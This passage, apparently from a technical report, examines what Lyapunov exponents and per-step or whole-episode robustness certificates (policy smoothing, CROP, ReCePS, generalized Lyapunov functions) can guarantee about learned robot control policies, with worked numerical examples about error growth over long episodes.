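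The ranking of walkers can even reverse in this simplified case. Suppose a second walker corrects only 5% of an error per stride, and the paired strides start equally close relative to that walker's overall variation. The gap then grows only about fivefold in the first stride, so the walker with weaker correction has the smaller short-term exponent. The example shows that a positive slope alone is poor evidence of chaos. It does not prove that gait studies rank real people wrongly, because human walking has many more variables and errors can grow and shrink within a single stride.

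Two studies can also report different exponents for the same way of walking because they use different measurements or reconstruct the state differently. *Validity and Sensitivity of an Inertial Measurement Unit-Driven Biomechanical Model* measures the slope over half a stride too, but reconstructs the state with five dimensions instead of 12. *Fractional Stability of Trunk Acceleration Dynamics of Daily-Life Walking* notes that researchers may use positions, velocities or joint angles and choose the delay from the data.

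Falls are even harder to predict. *The Maximum Lyapunov Exponent During Walking and Running* defines a stable gait as one that continues without a fall despite disturbances, and notes that recent reviews favour the exponent as a measure of this stability. But the exponent is calculated from small variations during ordinary walking. As with the passive walkers, a person who corrects small errors quickly may still fall after a large disturbance such as a trip.

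To test whether the exponent predicts falls, a study would need to record people walking and then count their falls over the following months. It would also need to check whether the exponent improves predictions based on simpler measures such as walking speed or leg strength. Even if the exponent predicted falls, this would not show that small errors had grown into falls, because poor balance or weak muscles could raise the exponent and separately cause falls.

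## What per-step action certificates say about whole episodes

Counts of falls or dropped balls describe past episodes. A per-step action certificate gives a guarantee in advance, but only about the policy's next command. Even with a certificate at every step, the episode's outcome depends on how the physical system responds to the errors the certificate allows.

### When a certificate is uninformative

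At each state s, the certificate defines a set C(s) of actions that the policy might take when its observation contains an error of the stated size. For continuous motor commands, C(s) consists of all actions within U of π(s). From a given starting state, the robot could take any action in C(s) at each state s it reaches. The certificate determines whether the episode succeeds exactly when all the possible action sequences succeed or all of them fail.

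The leaning robot from the start of the report shows both cases. Without correction, its lean grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and an action of size 1 changes the lean by 0.5. Suppose the robot starts upright and falls when its lean reaches 1, and a certificate limits the action error to 0.1. The error can then add at most 0.05 to the lean at each step.

With K = −0.8, the closed loop multiplies the lean by 0.8 per step. Even if every error pushes the same way, the lean never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25, so the certificate determines the outcome of an episode of any length. With K = −0.3, the factor is 1.05. The robot stays upright if there are no errors but falls at step 15 if they all push the same way, so the same certificate determines the outcome only for episodes of up to 14 steps.

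Two simulated episodes that use only certified actions but end differently are enough to show that a certificate is uninformative. Showing that it guarantees a single outcome requires a proof that covers every sequence of certified actions. A robot with an uninformative certificate may still be safe, because the bound U may be loose and real sensor errors may never push in the same direction for 15 steps.

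### How small the errors must be over 1,000 steps

The exponents that Young and Pugeault measured for Humanoid Walk give a sense of scale. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot can tolerate a final state error of 0.1. If one error enters at the start, its largest acceptable size is 0.1/e^(λT). If an equal error enters at every step, always in the growing direction, the total multiplies each error by

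(e^(λT) − 1) / (e^λ − 1).

| | SAC | SAC + GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| λ per step | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
| Growth of an error over 1,000 steps | 2 × 10^83 | 30 |
| Largest single error at the start | about 10^−84 | about 0.003 |
| Largest error at every step | about 10^−85 | about 0.00001 |

No sensor or motor is nearly as precise as the SAC figures require. Even a double-precision rounding error of 10^−16 would grow to 0.1 in about 180 steps. For the original policy, a bound on continuous actions would have to be practically zero to imply anything about step 1,000.

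Repeated errors barely change the SAC figure because the earliest errors make up most of the total. After fine-tuning, old errors hardly grow, so the 1,000 errors add up almost equally and the tolerance falls nearly 300-fold. If each step adds an error of 0.001, the total reaches 0.1 after about 16 steps under the original policy and about 86 under the fine-tuned one. An exponent near zero is therefore not enough for long episodes with fresh errors. At λ = −0.0034, the tolerance per step would be about 0.00035, about 30 times the tolerance at +0.0034.

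These figures are estimates from average growth rates, not sound bounds. The exponents are averages over 100 starting states, and Young and Pugeault give an uncertainty of ±0.0125 for the SAC policy. Over 1,000 steps, that uncertainty alone changes the tolerance by a factor of about 270,000 in either direction. A single episode may also contain a landing that amplifies errors far more than an average step. Errors may instead cancel or stop growing, which would make the estimate too strict.

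A sound bound would have to assume the largest possible stretch at every step, which makes it too pessimistic to use. If the fine-tuned policy's loop could stretch an error by a factor of 1.5 at its worst moment, compounding that factor over 1,000 steps would give a tolerance of about 10^−177, even though the loop barely amplifies errors on average.

The table also refers to errors in the state, which are about B times the action errors, so a robot whose joints respond strongly to small commands needs a tighter certificate.

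### Drift away from the certified states

Suppose an engineer runs the policy once without disturbance and computes a certificate at each of the 1,000 states it visits. If an action changes, the robot reaches a state that isn't one of those, and the next certificate may not apply to it.

If the certificate at a state covers every observation within 0.01 of it and the sensor error is at most 0.005, the certificate still applies when the robot has drifted by up to 0.005. At the original SAC rate, a drift of 0.0001 would grow to 0.005 in about 20 steps. At the fine-tuned rate, this would take about 1,150 steps, longer than the episode, if no new errors entered.

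Computing a new certificate at every state the robot reaches avoids this problem, but the guarantees then become available only as the episode unfolds, so they can't rule out a fall in advance. Doing that requires a certificate for a whole region of states and a proof that the robot stays in the region.

### When every certified action is unchanged

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a certificate can prove that a disturbance does not change its choice. If the starting state is the same, the physics is deterministic and every action is certified, the disturbed episode is identical to the undisturbed one. This is true however chaotic the system is, because there is no difference for the dynamics to amplify.

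Wu and colleagues use this fact to certify returns. At each step, they compute a certified radius, and the policy's choice stays the same for any observation error smaller than that radius. If the actual error is below the smallest radius in the episode, the return is unchanged.

The weakest step therefore determines the guarantee, even if its action hardly matters. In the game Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius rises as the ball flies towards the player's paddle and drops after the opponent misses. When the ball is far away, the policy rates the actions almost equally, so a small error can change which one it picks. The change may not affect the score, but the proof that the episode is identical no longer holds.

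The radii also come from random sampling, so each holds only with a certain confidence. Wu and colleagues set the error rate α to 5% per state and give (1 − α)^N as the confidence for N attackable states. They note that N is usually small in practice because an attacker can alter only some of the steps. But if all 200 steps of an episode were attackable, the guaranteed confidence would be 0.95^200, or about 0.004%. Restoring it to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.026% per state, which by their formula takes only about 2.8 times as many samples for the same precision.

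Most walking and grasping policies produce continuous commands, so this exception does not apply to them directly. Rounding the commands to a grid would remove many small differences, but a command near the boundary between two grid values could still jump to the next value. With a grid spacing of 0.01 and an action error of 0.0001, about 2% of commands would be close enough to a boundary to change. If one motor's commands are spread evenly and independently, the chance that none of them is that close to a boundary in 1,000 steps is about two in a billion.

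A physical robot does not meet another condition, because nobody can repeat its starting state exactly. Neither does a simulator that adds its own rounding noise. In both cases, the certificate can still prove that the commands at a given state do not change, but these differences may make the two episodes diverge.

### Short episodes, walls and wide margins

Continuous-action certificates can be informative when errors have little time to grow. At the SAC exponent of 0.1918, and with the total again limited to 0.1, the robot could tolerate an error of about 0.0036 at each of ten steps. This could help a controller that checks a short stretch of motion and then measures the state again. Wu and colleagues suggest a related extension in which one certificate covers several consecutive actions.

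Contacts that remove errors can make the certificate informative over longer episodes. Suppose a box is 30 cm from a wall and the robot plans to push it 40 cm, using an arm that yields when the box meets resistance. If the certificate keeps the total push within 10% of the plan, the box would travel at least 36 cm without the wall, so every certified sequence brings it to the wall.

Trajectories can diverge and still have the same outcome, as when a chaotic walking robot never comes close to a fall. We can prove this without tracking the distance between runs by finding a set of upright states where every certified action from any state in the set keeps the robot in the set. If the robot starts in this set and takes only certified actions, it stays upright for the whole episode.

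The rimless wheel has this property when every slope lies between 4 and 12 degrees. Finding such a set is much harder for a humanoid with dozens of state variables.

### Certifying the return with noise

Some methods certify the return of the whole episode without tracking errors step by step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this by adding normally distributed noise to every observation before the policy receives it. An attacker may also alter the observations, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the episode does not exceed a budget B.

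If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p without an attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is 74% when B = σ and 36% when B = 2σ.

The Lyapunov exponent does not appear, for the same reason that noise smoothed the average return earlier. All the noise in an episode can be treated as one long list of numbers. Some lists lead to success and others to failure, and in a chaotic system the boundary between them may be extremely jagged. However jagged it is, the attack shifts the centre of the noise distribution by at most B, which can move only a limited amount of probability from success to failure.

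An attacker can watch how the robot reacts and choose later alterations based on the noise so far, so the disturbed distribution is no longer a shifted copy of the original. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an attacker can do no more damage than one who, in the environment least favourable to the robot, uses the whole budget to alter a single number in the first observation.

The budget B grows with the length of the episode, since an observation error of size ε at each of T steps gives B = ε√T. Suppose a walker stays upright in 95% of 1,000-step episodes with observation noise of 0.03. If an attacker adds an error of 0.001 at every step, B is about 0.032 and the walker stays upright in at least 72% of episodes. The theorem doesn't require the physics to be smooth, so the result would hold even with hard impacts.

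The guarantee requires a policy that works with the noise switched on, and the noise must be about 30 times larger than the error at each step. The guarantee is a probability over many noisy runs, so it doesn't show whether a particular run will succeed. It covers errors in observations, not a slipping motor or an uneven floor.

### What policy smoothing has certified

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks and computed a certificate for each from 10,000 noisy episodes at 95% confidence. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road, and they ended each episode after 250 steps. Their version of Pong ended after one point, which typically took about 100 steps. In Mountain Car, the only task with continuous actions, a car must build up speed to climb a hill within 999 steps.

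On Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than the measured return of an undefended policy under attack. This is a strong result because the guarantee covers every attack within the budget, while the undefended policy faced only one kind.

The certificate was vacuous for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The proof allows for an environment in which an early error affects all later rewards as much as possible. In Pong, each point is nearly a fresh start, so an attacker has to use part of the budget on every point. Disturbing 21 points equally takes about 4.6 times the budget needed for one, but the certificate doesn't account for this. It also wouldn't account for a walker's full recovery after each stumble, which prevents errors from accumulating.

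*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extended return certificates to other kinds of disturbance. The method samples noisy episodes and calculates how far an attack could lower the average return by making bad episodes more likely and good ones less likely. This reweighting is limited by a measure of the difference between the distributions of episodes with and without the attack, which makes finding the worst case a convex optimisation problem.

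Mu and colleagues' method, formulated for policies that choose from a list of actions, can cover changes to actions as well as observations. It assumes a limit on how many entries the attacker alters rather than on how much each one changes. They report higher guaranteed returns than earlier methods against the kind of observation attack that Kumar and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues had proved their bound tight, so a valid improvement on it must come mainly from making better use of a limited number of sampled episodes.

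### Searching every possible episode

*CROP*, by Wu and colleagues, certifies returns in two ways. One adds noise throughout the episode, as policy smoothing does, and gives a lower bound on a percentile of the return. With an observation error of 0.01 at each of 500 steps and noise of 1, the median return under attack is at least the 41st percentile of the sampled returns. Unlike policy smoothing's bound, this one does not cover an attacker who adapts during the episode.

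The other method, CROP-LoRE, searches through the episodes that could occur. At each state, the policy scores every action by averaging over many noisy copies of the observation. Wu and colleagues rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action scores q₁ and another scores q, the second can replace the best only if the observation error is at least

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Suppose σ is 1 and three actions score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The second action becomes possible at an error of 0.26 and the third at 0.52. At an error of 0.4, the search must follow the first two actions but can ignore the third.

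The search then works as follows:

1. Compute these thresholds at the starting state and follow every action that the error makes possible.
2. At each new state, compute the thresholds again and branch in the same way until the episode ends.
3. Take the lowest return among all the finished episodes as the guarantee.
4. Raise the allowed error to the next value at which some action becomes possible, and explore the new branches.

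The search recomputes the thresholds at every new state, so its guarantee remains valid after the robot drifts. It also allows action changes that do no harm. It follows all the certified action sequences and returns the worst one.

The number of branches makes the search difficult. With two possible actions at each step, ten steps give 1,024 episodes and 200 steps give about 10^60. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for Pong and Freeway, but only ten for Cartpole and for Highway, a driving task, because those two give rewards frequently. The search took from a few hours to five days.

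The search saves time by dropping branches that cannot lower the guarantee and by storing states it has already explored. Storing states helps only if different branches reach exactly the same state, which can happen in a simple video game but is unlikely for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, especially if its trajectories diverge.

Some certified returns on Freeway were:

| Training method | Observation error allowed | Smoothing noise σ | Certified return |
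|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP (CVX) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The error is the total change across an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Both training methods are designed to make the policy less sensitive to such changes. More smoothing does not always help, because it also brings the actions' scores closer together. On Pong, the search could certify a return above zero only for a small range of errors.

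These 2021 results show that a return certificate can work when many individual actions are uncertain, but their tasks are very different from walking or grasping. Mountain Car is the only one with continuous actions, and it has no changing contacts. Pong has a bouncing ball but no friction and no body that can fall over. Later work on return certificates includes the 2026 paper *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

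### Errors that come from learning

All these certificates compare what a policy does given a correct observation with what it does given a disturbed one, so they do not show that the policy performs well without the disturbance.

Suppose an expert controls the leaning robot with K = −0.8, and a policy trained on its demonstrations learns K = −0.3. At a lean of 0.01, which is typical of the expert's states, their actions differ by only 0.005. But the expert shrinks the lean by 20% per step, while the policy increases it by 5%.

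The learner is the worse policy but has the better certificate, because a sensor error of 0.1 changes its action by only 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the expert. A policy with K = 0 ignores the sensor, so no observation error can change its action, but the slightest initial lean still makes the robot fall.

A bounded observation error can change from step to step, but its effect on the action stays below U at every certified state. A learning error, which is the difference between the learner and the expert, depends on the state. It can grow as the robot moves away from the demonstrations, and the learner's certificate does not limit it.

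*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, proves that this can be unavoidable for a learner that sees only demonstrations. The paper constructs two robots, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot determine from the demonstrations which robot it has.

A simplified version with one variable shows how the wrong correction does damage. Suppose that without correction, both robots multiply an error by 0.5 at each step. A correction of size 0.8 changes this factor to −0.3 on one robot, but to 1.3 on the other, which responds in the opposite direction. After 50 steps, an error on the second robot has grown about 500,000-fold. The learner could avoid this growth here by making no correction, but in the paper's construction that would mean copying the demonstrations badly.

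Even when the expert is smooth, any algorithm that produces a smooth, deterministic policy can therefore have an execution error that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. Adding random noise whose size does not depend on the state does not remove the problem. With discrete actions, by contrast, earlier work showed that errors grow at most polynomially with episode length.

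The result concerns a worst case, and the paper identifies ways to avoid it. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, ordinary imitation works with limited error growth. More complex policies can also help. In a simulation of the difficult system, a standard imitation policy accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time improved the results further. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the robot was stable without control.

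If the robot is unstable without control, as a standing humanoid is, none of these changes to the policy can rule out exponential error growth in the worst case. The learner then needs something more than demonstrations of the expert's normal behaviour, such as further interaction with the robot or the expert, or demonstrations from a wide enough range of states.

### Certifying the closed loop

A stability certificate covers how the policy and the physics together change an error, which an action certificate leaves out. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the robot settles at the target from any nearby state. A Lyapunov exponent, despite the shared name, is a measured average and proves nothing about individual runs.

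Finding such a function for a learned policy is difficult. One candidate is the policy's value function, which estimates future penalties, but discounting can make it unsuitable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state doubles at each step without control. With equal penalties on the state and the action, the optimal controller stabilises the system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At lower values, future penalties are discounted so heavily that stopping the growth would add more penalty than it saves.

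A standard method that adds a correction to the value function can prove stability in this example only for γ above 0.809. It requires V to fall at every step. Long and colleagues let V rise for a step, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next few steps is below its present value. If V goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.5, it fails the usual condition, but with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 the average is 0.675, which is below 1. In their example, looking two steps ahead lowers the provable threshold from 0.809 to 0.623, and looking further ahead brings it closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

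For learned policies, they train a neural network to supply the correction and the weights. They report that this certifies policies trained on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. Training the policy and the certificate together also let them verify a larger part of the basin of attraction than the one-step condition did.

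Stability alone does not say how large an error the robot can withstand at every step. For that, the proof also needs a rate. Suppose V shrinks by at least a factor ρ per step without errors, with ρ below 1, and the allowed action errors add at most c to it. Then

V(t) ≤ ρ^t V(0) + c/(1 − ρ).

The stability certificate gives ρ, and the action certificate, combined with the effect of an action on V, gives c. For the leaning robot with K = −0.8, V can be the size of the lean, so ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.05, which gives the limit of 0.25 again. If every state within the limit is upright, all the certified action sequences succeed. The proof requires both certificates to hold throughout that region, because the state can drift within it.

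The theory of Long and colleagues assumes that the robot can rest at the target state and that the dynamics and policy are at least locally Lipschitz. A robot in a steady gait does not rest, but the gait is a fixed point of the step map, so a similar certificate could apply from one landing to the next. The certified region would have to exclude states from which a foot grazes the ground, because the square-root law makes the map non-Lipschitz there.
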